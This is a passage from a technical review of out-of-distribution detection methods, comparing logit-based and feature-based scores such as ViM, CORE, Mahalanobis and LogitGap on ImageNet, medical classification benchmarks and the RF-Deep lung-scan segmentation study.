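The constant $\alpha$ scales the residual so that, on average over the training data, the extra logit is as large as the largest ordinary logit. If a typical training scan has a residual of 0.5 and a largest logit of 5, then $\alpha$ is 10. Scan A gets an OOD probability of 0.6%, and scan B gets almost 100%. Ranking inputs by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by $\alpha r(z) + E(x)$, the scaled residual plus the energy score.

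ViM averaged an AUROC of 90.91% over four sets of outliers on BiT, an ImageNet classifier, compared with 86.62% for the best existing score. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan did not test ViM on the lung scans because it uses no labelled outliers.

CORE, a detector from March 2026, scores a different remainder. It removes from $z$ only the part that points along $w$, the weights of the predicted class:

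$$z_{\perp} = z - \frac{z \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

For each class, CORE averages the direction of $z_{\perp}$ over some training images, and about 13 per class are enough on ImageNet. It then measures how typical a new input is by the cosine between the input's $z_{\perp}$ and the average direction for its predicted class. In the example, the predicted class is tumour, with weights (1, 0, 1), so the remainders are (1.5, 1, −1.5) for scan A and (−0.5, −1, 0.5) for scan B. If A's remainder points in the typical direction for tumours, its cosine is 1 and B's is −0.87.

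The final score is the sum of this cosine and the energy score, with both put on the same scale first. The table gives each network's AUROC in percent, averaged over eight sets of outliers.

| Network and training data | Energy alone | Cosine alone | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
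| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| Average | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 |

The combination beat both of its parts on every network. CORE had the highest average of the 17 detectors compared, ahead of a refined Mahalanobis distance at 83.6% and ViM at 81.6%. However, a detector that combines two distances did better on the two CIFAR-100 networks, reaching 87.7% and 85.1%.

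CORE removes the weights of only one class, so the remainder can still affect the other logits. In scan A, for instance, the remainder lowers the background logit by 0.5. *CORE*'s description of the remainder as everything the classifier discards is therefore not quite right. The ViT-B/16 result also can't come from the null space, since that network normally has none. The cosine must be using evidence that is present in the 1,000 logits but that the energy score averages away. For the lung network, better use of the logits might therefore provide some of RF-Deep's advantage, although two logits per voxel provide much less information than 1,000.

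### What disappears before the last layer

RF-Deep takes its features from the encoder, many layers before the logits, so the null space of the last layer is only part of the explanation. Information can disappear at any layer. If two scans produce the same output at one layer, every later layer that depends only on that output will also produce the same output for both.

Training does little to preserve this evidence through to the logits, because the training loss depends only on the final output. The lung network, for example, has to label an artery as background whether or not contrast dye makes it bright. Preserving the brightness does not reduce the loss, and suppressing it may help if bright arteries would otherwise lead to false outlines. Yet brightness in the lung arteries could help a detector recognise an embolism scan. Training allows the network to discard such evidence but does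 not require it, so only experiments can show how much survives at each layer.

Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) reported an early experiment of this kind in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*. They argued that the last layers of a classifier separate familiar images into one cluster per class, so a detector has to distinguish outliers from many clusters, whereas familiar images form a single group in a suitable earlier layer. For each layer, they averaged every channel over the image, much as RF-Deep does, and trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around familiar examples without using outliers.

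The best layer was always an early one. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it was the same layer for all four sets of outliers. However, finding the best layer required some outliers, and it changed with the training data. The test may also have favoured early layers because the outliers came from other image collections. Early layers respond to differences in sharpness or image processing as well as in content.

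More recent results give less support to using one early layer alone. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared layers in seven families of vision networks, with ImageNet-1k as the ID data. The study passed each layer's features through the network's own final classification step and scored the image by its largest class probability. For CLIP, this step compares the image with a text description of each class and converts the results into probabilities. In most networks the last layer was the best single layer, and the exceptions were small and inconsistent.

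Averaging the scores of several layers helped more. Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose which layers to average without using any outliers. They tried many combinations, all including the last layer, and computed the averaged scores of unlabelled ID images for each. They kept the combination whose scores were most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of their histogram. The table gives the results for four versions of CLIP, averaged over four sets of outliers. FPR95 is the share of outliers that pass as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images.

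| Version of CLIP | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, several layers | FPR95, last layer | FPR95, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 89.9% | 93.4% | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.8% | 93.5% | 42.3% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 90.0% | 90.8% | 45.2% | 41.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 37.2% | 37.1% |

The gain was large for the two smaller transformers and almost zero for the largest one. It also varied between outlier datasets. With ViT-B/16, AUROC rose from 86.2% to 94.8% on textures and from 73.5% to 81.0% on NINCO, a set of near-OOD images, but fell from 92.6% to 89.7% on one set of scene photographs.

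Outside CLIP, combining layers made little difference to transformers trained with class labels, and the other model families improved moderately or unreliably. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute this to how much the layers differ. CLIP's layers contain varied information but tend to agree on the predicted class, while the layers of supervised transformers are more redundant. Another possible reason is that the final classification step learned to interpret the last layer's features. When it received early features from a supervised transformer, it gave nearly equal probabilities to all the classes, so those features could contain useful evidence that this step can't extract. RF-Deep avoids the problem by training a new classifier directly on the features.

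### Why a weak layer can still help

A layer that separates ID from OOD images less well than another can still improve a combination of the two, because they make different errors. Suppose the average scores of ID and OOD images differ by 2 in one layer and by 1 in another, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1 in both layers.

| Score | Average gap | Standard deviation | AUROC |
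|---|---|---|---|
| Better layer | 2 | 1 | 92% |
| Weaker layer | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| Average of both, unrelated errors | 1.5 | 0.71 | 93% |
| Average of both, identical errors | 1.5 | 1 | 86% |

Averaging across layers narrows the gap between ID and OOD images, but it reduces the noise even more when the layers' errors are unrelated. If the errors are identical, the noise stays the same and adding the weaker layer only does harm. Meza De la Jara and colleagues also state, as a proposition, that averaging makes the gap wider than in the best single layer. This is impossible because the gap between two averages is the average of the gaps, so the benefit must come from reduced noise.

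*X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the features themselves instead of the scores. It calculates an importance weight for each layer of a pretrained transformer, mixes the layers' features using these weights, and computes the Mahalanobis distance in the mixed space. The paper reports that this improves detection both with and without fine-tuning, including on data in which some classes are rare. In the tests on lung scans, however, it did not improve on MD-Deep. Mixing requires the right weights in advance, whereas RF-Deep concatenates the features from all the encoder outputs and the forest then selects among them.

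### Which encoder stages matter for the lung scans

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained RF-Deep's forest on the features of one encoder stage at a time. For kidney cancer and healthy pancreas scans, a single stage was enough to reach an AUROC above 98%. Abdominal scans differ from lung cancer scans in both fine texture and large-scale anatomy, so the evidence appears throughout the encoder.

The choice of stage mattered much more for the two groups of chest scans. The first and second stages were the most useful, each with an AUROC of about 88% to 90%. Each roughly matched MaxLogit with only 96 or 192 numbers per block, though they also used labelled outliers. Using all the stages together raised the AUROC to between 93% and 96%, so the stages must contain partly different evidence.

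The early stages' strong performance fits the argument that later layers lose information irrelevant to the task, but doesn't prove it. Later stages have more features, up to 768, which makes it harder for a forest trained on a few dozen scans to pick out the informative ones. Early stages also describe fine detail, including image noise and sharpness, which depend on the scanner's settings as well as on the patient.

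### What the most influential features can tell us

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan used SHAP to find out which features RF-Deep relies on. SHAP divides a model's prediction among its input features by adding them in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose a forest predicts 0.5 with no features, 0.7 with only feature 1, 0.6 with only feature 2, and 0.9 with both. Feature 1 adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its contribution is 0.25. Feature 2 contributes the remaining 0.15 of the 0.4 total increase.

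Most of the important features differed between sets of outliers, but five of the 1,488 (65, 104, 131, 179 and 319) recurred. Features 104 and 179 were the two most important in all six sets, including two that the forests had not trained on. If the numbering follows the order of the encoder's outputs, the first three come from stage 1 and the other two from stage 2. Those stages supply only 19% of the features, so finding all five there would agree well with the results for single stages.

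Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan interpret the recurrence as evidence that RF-Deep learns features relevant to disease rather than signs of how each collection was acquired. SHAP can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures how much a feature affects the forest's output. A feature that responds to scanner noise would receive just as high a value if it separated the training scans.

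Some of the same features were likely to rank highly on the two new sets anyway, because the analysis applied the same ensemble of four forests to all six sets, and a forest can only use the features that its trees selected during training. The scans of embolism, kidney cancer and healthy pancreases have no disease in common, but none of them comes from the lung cancer collection. A feature that separates all of them from that collection therefore probably describes something typical of it, which could be the tumours or the way the hospitals acquired the scans. A more direct test would be to reconstruct the same patient's scan with different settings and check whether features 104 and 179 change.

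### When the features themselves overlap

Every detector in this section depends on ID and OOD inputs having different features. If a lung cancer scan and an embolism scan produced the same 1,488 features, any score computed from them would be the same for both scans, even if the detector had been trained on labelled outliers. If a fifth of embolism scans had features with exactly the same distribution as those of lung cancer scans, a detector that separated all the others perfectly would still have an AUROC of only 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

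Some overlap occurs in practice. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan projected the deep features onto two dimensions, the abdominal scans were almost separate from the lung cancer scans, while the chest outliers overlapped with them moderately. Such a plot can distort distances, so it shows only roughly how much the full features overlap. CORE had similar trouble when the outliers for a CIFAR-100 network came from CIFAR-10, which contains similar everyday objects. Adding the remainder to the energy score lowered AUROC from 79.2% to 77.4%. Even the labelled linear oracle of Li and colleagues detected near outliers imperfectly.

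Part of the overlap may come from how a detector summarises the features. RF-Deep, for example, averages them, which dilutes a strong response in one small spot. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that keeps more detail. For each channel in several layers, it records the minimum, the maximum and the share of positions with a positive response, then counts how many of these values fall outside the range found in similar training images. The maximum still shows a strong response in one small spot, even when the channel's average is low.

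## Where do logit-based scores fail, and where do they still do better?

Logit-based scores fail when a network is confident about unfamiliar inputs or unsure about familiar ones. On three medical classification benchmarks, they did little better than guessing, while some feature-based detectors did much better. On everyday photographs, logit-based scores beat several of those detectors. They are also often better at predicting which of a network's answers are wrong.

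### Doubt about the label and doubt about the input's origin

A classifier's logits measure doubt about which known class fits the input best, but an OOD detector needs to measure doubt about whether the input comes from the same kind of data as the training set. Li and colleagues argue that logit-based scores treat the first kind of doubt as if it were the second. The lung network could meet inputs that raise either kind of doubt, both or neither.

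| | Network is sure of the label | Network is unsure of the label |
|---|---|---|
| ID scan | A large, clear lung tumour | A small, faint lung tumour |
| OOD scan | An embolism that the network confidently outlines as a tumour | A kidney with a weak, uncertain outline |

A logit-based score flags scans that the classifier is unsure about, whereas a good OOD detector would flag scans unlike the training data. If the classifier was trained on tumours but not embolisms, a logit-based score can therefore raise a false alarm on a faint tumour and miss an embolism that the classifier labels confidently.

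Even an ideal classifier would have this problem. Suppose each input has a single feature $x$, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classes are equally common. A classifier with logits $x$ and $-x$ then gives exactly the right class probabilities for inputs from these two classes.

| Value of $x$ | Probability of the likelier class | Largest logit | Energy score | Density of familiar data |
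|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 | −1.13 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 10 | −10.00 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

MaxSoftmax, MaxLogit and energy all score an input at 10 as the most familiar of the three, even though it would almost never occur in the familiar data. They give the most anomalous score to an input at 0, which is common in that data. Real networks can behave similarly. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) cites a theoretical result that networks with ReLU units, a very common design, give high confidence to images far from their training data.

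Li and colleagues tested both kinds of failure on classifiers trained on ImageNet. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. The researchers used human annotations to find these photographs and found that the classifiers were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet images. Logit-based scores separated these ambiguous photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of near outliers, with an AUROC of only about 60%.

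Logit-based scores can also fail in the opposite way, when a classifier is confident about unfamiliar images. On photographs of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, the classifiers were about as certain of their labels as on familiar images, and all the logit-based scores performed close to chance. A smaller experiment shows the same failure in a two-class network. Trained only on cars and trucks, it labeled many dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

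These failures are common enough to affect results on whole datasets. Across 14 networks and three sets of outliers, MaxSoftmax accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ID images. On ImageNet-OOD, the figure ranged from 83.2% for ResNet-18 to 56.2% for the largest vision transformer.

Better classifiers tend to have more useful logits. Among 54 ImageNet networks, AUROC with MaxSoftmax generally rose with accuracy, but above about 75% accuracy, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD varied widely between networks with different pretraining data. Some of the best networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes, so they had already learned from similar images.

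Using features does not always solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained another network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy without learning to tell cats from dogs. When they used dogs as outliers, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. The logits could not have corrected this, because the network computes them from the same overlapping features.

### Do better uncertainty estimates help?

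A natural response is to train several networks and check whether they disagree. If two networks both give a scan a 50% probability of tumour, the scan itself may be ambiguous. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not settle the answer. The standard way to separate these cases is

$$H(\bar p) = \overline{H(p)} + I,$$

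where $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, $\overline{H(p)}$ is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and $I$ measures how much the networks disagree.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures uncertainty about the network's weights, not whether an input is OOD. With unlimited ID data, they argue, this uncertainty would vanish and so would the disagreement, but outliers would still exist. They trained a simple Bayesian classifier, which represents uncertainty about its own weights, to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As its training set grew, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier.

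The argument assumes that ID data can determine the network's behaviour everywhere. This may not be true of a flexible network, whose output on a kidney scan could remain undetermined however many lung cancer scans it is trained on. Several such networks could still disagree about the kidney scan.

The gains on medical images have been small, though. Anthony and Kamnitsas compared MaxSoftmax from a single network with the same score from an ensemble, on two medical datasets and two types of network. The ensemble raised AUROC by at most 0.9 points. They also measured disagreement directly with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off. This gave AUROCs between 49.5% and 55.8%, no better overall than MaxSoftmax.

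### Three medical classification benchmarks

The largest comparison on medical images is OpenMIBOOD, in which Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc detectors. Nine use only the network's outputs, six use only features, and nine use both. Its three benchmarks cover very different tasks.

| Benchmark | What the network classifies | Near-OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | Dividing cells, lookalikes and other tissue on microscope slides of one cancer | Slides of other human and canine cancers |
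| PhaKIR | Instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery | Other instruments and other operations |
| OASIS-3 | Healthy brains and brains with Alzheimer's disease on MRI | Strokes, brain tumours and CT scans |

Gutbrod and colleagues rank the detectors by average AUROC on near-OOD images, because they consider mistakes on these images the most likely to cause a misdiagnosis. The table shows AUROC in percent for some of the detectors. Here and below, "Mahalanobis" uses one layer of the network and MDSEns combines several.

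| Detector | Evidence used | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | Features | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |
| ViM | Features and logits | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Residual | Features | 65.8 | 77.0 | 96.7 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | Features | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 |
| MaxSoftmax | Logits | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
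| Energy | Logits | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| MaxLogit | Logits | 56.6 | 40.2 | 49.5 | 48.7 |

On average, the logit-based scores performed close to chance. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, MaxSoftmax accepted 91.7% of near-OOD images, while ViM accepted 48.8%.

ViM beat MaxSoftmax by an average of 27.5 points, but its lead varied widely between tasks. It was 45 points on the brain scans, 31 on the surgical videos and only 7 on the cells. Apart from MDSEns, none of the detectors worked well on the cells, so the benchmark does not support a general rule that features are sufficient. On the surgical videos, the nearest-neighbour distance also did little better than guessing.

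The brain benchmark has only two classes, which limits what any adjustment of the softmax can achieve. The two-class softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, so dividing both logits by a constant changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the scans. Temperature scaling does this division, and it had the same AUROC as MaxSoftmax on every group of brain outliers.

#### The Grasper and the empty picture

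In the surgical videos, the network had learned to recognise a gripping instrument called a grasper. When it used that label on familiar images, its average confidence was 79%. When Gutbrod and colleagues gave it images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs, its average confidence in the same label rose to 94%.

The network seems to use "grasper" for instruments that do not clearly belong to any other class. Output-based detectors had an average AUROC of 33.7% on the robotic instruments, so they usually ranked the outliers as more familiar than the in-distribution images. Reversing the scores would have given 66.3%, but a hospital could not know in advance that a score needed reversing.

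On a set of bowel images showing polyps, the network was again more confident than on familiar data, this time in the label "No-Instrument". This label was usually correct, because only ten of the 1,000 images contain an instrument. The images are still OOD, since they show a different organ and come from a different medical task. Better calibration would not help the detector here, because a better-calibrated network should also be confident in a label that is usually correct.

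Scores that combine logits with features can have the same weakness. On familiar surgical scenes with a medium amount of smoke, the energy score had an AUROC of only 23.7%, and ViM, which includes it, did worse than Residual alone.

#### Why the top result is misleading

MDSEns computes a Mahalanobis distance at every layer of the network and takes a weighted average of the distances. It sets the weights by logistic regression on labelled ID and OOD images, so it learns from outliers, as RF-Deep does. Most competing methods use outliers only to tune a few settings, if they use them at all.

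MDSEns's results also depend heavily on how the images were acquired. In two of the cell benchmark's seven near-OOD groups, the slides came from the same institution and scanner as the ID slides and were stained by the same method. MDSEns had AUROCs of 71.5% and 73.8% on these two groups, compared with 99% or more on the other five. It seems to detect differences in scanner and staining much more easily than a different kind of cancer. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to its use of early layers, which respond to basic properties such as edges and colours, and they mark its overall result as potentially misleading.

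Without MDSEns, the other five feature-only detectors averaged 60.9% on the cells, 65.4% on the surgical videos and 90.6% on the brain scans. The nine output-based detectors averaged 55.8%, 49.5% and 52.1%. The feature-only detectors therefore still did better on average, but their lead on the cells was small. The surgical result is also based on limited ID data, since all 427 ID test frames came from a single operation.

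### Natural images give a different ranking

Gutbrod and colleagues also ran the 24 detectors on a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table compares their average AUROCs, in percent.

| Detector | Medical, near-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSoftmax | 53.2 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| MaxLogit | 48.7 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 48.8 | 76.4 | 89.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.6 | 55.4 | 74.2 |
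| Relative Mahalanobis | 63.9 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.6 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 80.7 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ASH | 57.6 | 79.6 | 96.5 |
| SCALE | 59.7 | 81.4 | 96.5 |

On near-OOD photographs, MaxLogit beat the Mahalanobis distance by 21 points and ViM by 4 points. On the medical images, it lost to the Mahalanobis distance by 30 points. MDSEns, the best detector on the medical images, fell to 54.5% on the photographs.

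Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that methods based on probabilities or logits do better on natural images, but on ImageNet logits work best when combined with information from the features. Relative Mahalanobis, which uses only features, did about as well as the logit-based scores on near outliers. Its score is the input's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the training data as a whole. ViM was better than the plain logit-based scores on far outliers. The best detectors, SCALE and ASH, adjust the features before computing the energy score.

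The reason for the reversal is uncertain. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, so familiar images form more compact groups in feature space. Pixel brightness had a standard deviation of about 0.15 in two of the medical datasets and 0.23 in ImageNet. Nobody tested this explanation directly, and the benchmarks also differ in their networks and amount of training data.

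The number of classes could also matter because more logits can describe more kinds of doubt. LogitGap, the score that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes use of this. It sorts the logits from largest to smallest and averages the gap between the first and each of the others:

$$\text{LogitGap}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\left(z'_1 - z'_j\right),$$

where $z'_j$ is the $j$-th largest logit. A larger gap indicates a more familiar input. Consider two invented images with four possible classes.

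| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 10, 8, 2, 2 | 10, 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 |
| Largest logit | 10 | 10 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| LogitGap | 6.0 | 3.1 |

Image A resembles two classes and clearly does not belong to the others, like a photo of a familiar kind of dog that could be either of two breeds. Image B resembles every class a little. MaxLogit and MaxSoftmax do not separate the two images, but LogitGap scores B as less familiar. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where OOD images tended to have lower top logits and higher logits for the other classes. With hundreds of classes, logits can therefore separate some uncertainty about an image's class from uncertainty about whether the image is in-distribution.

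In a network with many classes, most logits are for classes unrelated to the image and mainly add noise. Liang and colleagues therefore average over only the highest few logits in their score, LogitGap. They choose how many by comparing up to 100 ID images with artificial outliers, made by mixing the ID images' features and adding noise. They report that LogitGap beat existing logit-based scores in tests with CLIP, both with no training images and with a few per class.

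Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It states that LogitGap has a false positive rate no higher than MaxSoftmax's when the softmax temperature is above $2(K-1)$. For 1,000 classes this means a temperature above 1,998, whereas the ordinary softmax uses 1. At such high temperatures $T$, the largest probability is approximately

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z'_1 - \bar z}{T}\right),$$

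where $\bar z$ is the average logit. This ranks images in nearly the same order as LogitGap, so the guarantee applies where the two scores hardly differ. The case for LogitGap rests on its experimental results.

For the lung network, LogitGap would rank individual voxels in the same order as the softmax probability, because with two classes it is the difference between the two logits.

### Why MaxLogit misses outliers in tumour segmentation

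Logit-based scores did much better on the lung scans than on the medical classification benchmarks, with AUROCs of 87% to 89% on chest outliers. To find out why these scores still did worse than RF-Deep, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan compared the logits in a thin ring at the boundary of each predicted tumour with those in its interior. The table gives the average tumour logit, with the standard deviation across scans.

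| Scans | Whole prediction | Boundary | Interior | Interior divided by boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 2.63 ± 0.80 | 1.13 ± 0.35 | 3.25 ± 0.92 | 2.9 |
| Embolism | 1.42 ± 0.56 | 0.74 ± 0.25 | 1.92 ± 0.62 | 2.6 |
| COVID-negative | 1.27 ± 0.70 | 0.82 ± 0.41 | 2.01 ± 0.73 | 2.5 |
| Kidney cancer | 1.09 ± 0.40 | 0.85 ± 0.34 | 1.57 ± 0.49 | 1.8 |
| Healthy pancreas | 1.08 ± 0.60 | 0.66 ± 0.32 | 1.55 ± 0.75 | 2.3 |

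The scores of individual scans overlap widely, despite the difference in averages. Lung cancer scores ranged from 0.12 to 4.33 and embolism scores from 0.09 to 3.67. This overlap alone can account for MaxLogit's errors. If both groups' scores followed bell curves with the averages and spreads in the table, MaxLogit's AUROC on embolism scans would be 89%, close to the 88.8% that Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan measured.

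In every group, the interior had higher logits than the boundary. One would expect this from doubt about the label, because the exact edge of a tumour is hard to place even on a familiar scan. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan argue that this shared pattern makes the groups harder to separate. They write that the interior is about three times as high as the boundary for ID scans and that this ratio persists in all the OOD datasets. But in their own figures the ratio is between 1.8 and 2.6 for the outliers, so it might help to separate the groups.

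However, removing the uncertain boundary would probably not help. For embolism scans, the same bell-curve calculation gives an AUROC of 88% for the interior alone and 82% for the boundary alone, both lower than for the whole prediction.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also criticise MaxLogit for ignoring the size of the predicted tumour, since many false detections are small, scattered regions with high logits. But size still affects the average logit indirectly, because small regions consist mostly of boundary. For example, if a real tumour has logits of 3.25 inside and 1.13 in an outer layer one voxel thick, a smaller tumour with the same logits would have a lower average.

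| Shape of the predicted tumour | Share of voxels in the interior | MaxLogit average |
|---|---|---|
| Cube 20 voxels wide | 73% | 2.68 |
| Cube 5 voxels wide | 22% | 1.59 |

The small tumour's logits in each part are the same as the large tumour's, but its average is close to that of a typical embolism scan. A clinic using MaxLogit could therefore get more false alarms from patients with small tumours.

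In one example scan, the logits of an outlier had nearly the same pattern as those of a real tumour. MaxLogit missed the outlier, but RF-Deep detected it. In another scan, both detectors were wrong.

### Text, and tasks without class logits

Li and colleagues found similar failures in BART, a language model trained here to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on the kind of text it was trained on, which ranged from fiction to conversation transcripts. They then tested it on two other collections of sentence pairs, one based on image captions (SNLI) and one on questions about Wikipedia articles (QNLI).

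At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, the four logit-based scores accepted 95% to 96% of the caption pairs, which is no better than guessing. On the Wikipedia pairs, they accepted between 83% and 88% according to the paper's table, but more than 92% according to its text.

Accepting the SNLI captions is a less serious failure than accepting the Wikipedia pairs. The captions differ from the training data in style but use the same three labels, so BART can still give the right answer, and many users would want the model to tolerate the change. The Wikipedia pairs involve a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

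Logit-based scores are sometimes unavailable in some tasks. A regression network that predicts a material's strength outputs a number instead of class scores, so MaxSoftmax, MaxLogit and energy are undefined. An object-detection network has class logits for the objects it finds, but if it classifies an unfamiliar object as background, there is no detection to score. Features are available in both cases, but they may not separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

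### Finding outliers and predicting errors are different goals

A hospital may care more about whether the network's answer is right than about where the image came from. Predicting which answers are wrong is called failure detection. It can conflict with OOD detection because networks make mistakes on familiar inputs and can be right about unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images, 900 ID and 100 OOD. It misclassifies 90 ID images and 40 OOD images, so its error rate is 13%.

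| Perfect detector of | Images rejected | Correct answers lost | Errors left | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images | 100 | 60 | 90 | 10% |
| Wrong answers | 130 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The perfect OOD detector removes fewer than a third of the errors and rejects 60 OOD images that were classified correctly, which the perfect error detector keeps. If the OOD images belonged to none of the known classes, every answer on them would be wrong and the two goals would conflict less, but the OOD detector would still miss the errors on in-distribution images.

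Anthony and Kamnitsas measured both goals on photographs of skin lesions and breast ultrasound images. They trained networks on images without rulers or written annotations, then used 250 skin photographs with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with annotations as outliers. The correct diagnosis for each outlier was one of the network's classes, so the network could still classify the image correctly.

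They tested 16 detectors and averaged the results over five training runs. In the table, "finding outliers" is the usual AUROC for OOD detection, and "predicting errors" is the chance that a correct diagnosis gets a more favourable score than an incorrect one. All figures are percentages.

| Images and network | Goal | MaxSoftmax | MaxLogit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | Finding outliers | 49.3 | 48.6 | 76.9 |
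| | Predicting errors | 64.0 | 63.7 | 62.1 |
| Skin, VGG16 | Finding outliers | 51.9 | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| | Predicting errors | 62.0 | 61.9 | 57.8 |
| Breast, ResNet18 | Finding outliers | 55.8 | 57.9 | 77.1 |
| | Predicting errors | 66.3 | 69.7 | 52.7 |
| Breast, VGG16 | Finding outliers | 52.4 | 52.4 | 72.5 |
| | Predicting errors | 62.4 | 64.2 | 52.2 |

The Mahalanobis distance was much better at finding outliers, while the logit-based scores were better at predicting errors. Their advantage was 10 to 17 points on the breast images, but on the skin images it was only about 2 points with ResNet18 and 4 with VGG16. Even the logit-based scores predicted errors poorly, with no AUROC above 70% in the table.

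A wrong diagnosis on a familiar image often occurs when two classes look plausible, and logits measure this kind of doubt. Distance from the training data is a weak guide to accuracy because a ruler, for example, can make an image unusual without making the lesion harder to diagnose.

Predicting errors can mislead, because a network can be right for the wrong reason. Anthony and Kamnitsas covered each ruler or annotation with a patch from the same image, then ran the network again. Some diagnoses were correct only when the ruler or annotation was present. In some cases, its presence had also made the network more confident.

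They then used each score to discard predictions below a fixed threshold. MaxSoftmax made the remaining predictions more accurate, but it did not noticeably reduce the share of OOD images. Among the OOD predictions it kept, a larger proportion than before were correct only because of the ruler or annotation. A network that relies on rulers could fail at another hospital where they appear with different kinds of lesion. The Mahalanobis distance removed more OOD images but sometimes left the remaining predictions less accurate than the original set.

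Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both scores, first discarding images with unusual features and then those with low confidence. In their tests, the remaining predictions were the most accurate and the least influenced by rulers and annotations. This approach also discarded more images, which may explain part of the gain in accuracy, since a stricter threshold on MaxSoftmax alone would also have kept fewer predictions. A fairer test would have each method discard the same number of images.

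A similar combination could suit the lung network. RF-Deep screens whole scans for the pipeline, and Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan state that it does not address false detections on lung cancer scans. A scan can therefore pass RF-Deep even if the network has outlined a blood vessel as a second tumour. A logit-based score for each outlined region might flag that mistake, but neither the RF-Deep experiments nor the tests on skin and breast images measured this.

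## Why are near-distribution cases harder than far ones?

Near-OOD scans are harder to detect mainly because they differ from the training data in fewer ways. An abdominal scan shows different organs from a lung cancer scan and usually covers more of the body, so a detector that responds to either difference can flag it. An embolism scan shows the same organs as a lung cancer scan and differs only in the disease and some imaging details.

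Researchers label whole datasets "near" or "far", and these labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. On one benchmark of surgical images, 19 of 24 detectors did worse on the far-OOD images than on the near-OOD ones.

### How researchers assign the labels

The main studies use different rules, and none of them measures distance in the features of the network under test.

| Test | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Basis for the split |
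|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD v1.5, CIFAR-10 | Photographs of other objects | Digits, textures and scenes | Image content |
| OpenOOD v1.5, ImageNet | SSB-hard and NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O | Results of existing detectors |
| OpenMIBOOD | Mostly related diseases or operations | Other medical fields or organs | The researchers' judgement |
| RF-Deep | Other diseases in the chest | Abdominal scans | Body part |

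Zhang and colleagues found ImageNet's 1,000 classes too varied to divide outliers by meaning, so they looked at how well detectors did on each set of outliers and called the difficult sets near-OOD. Near-OOD images are therefore harder on ImageNet partly by definition. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this split and describes it as based on difficulty.

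The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD varies between studies. OpenOOD v1.5 classifies OpenImage-O as far-OOD, but *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) gives it as an example of near-OOD data and reserves "far" for images of a completely different type, such as textures and digits.

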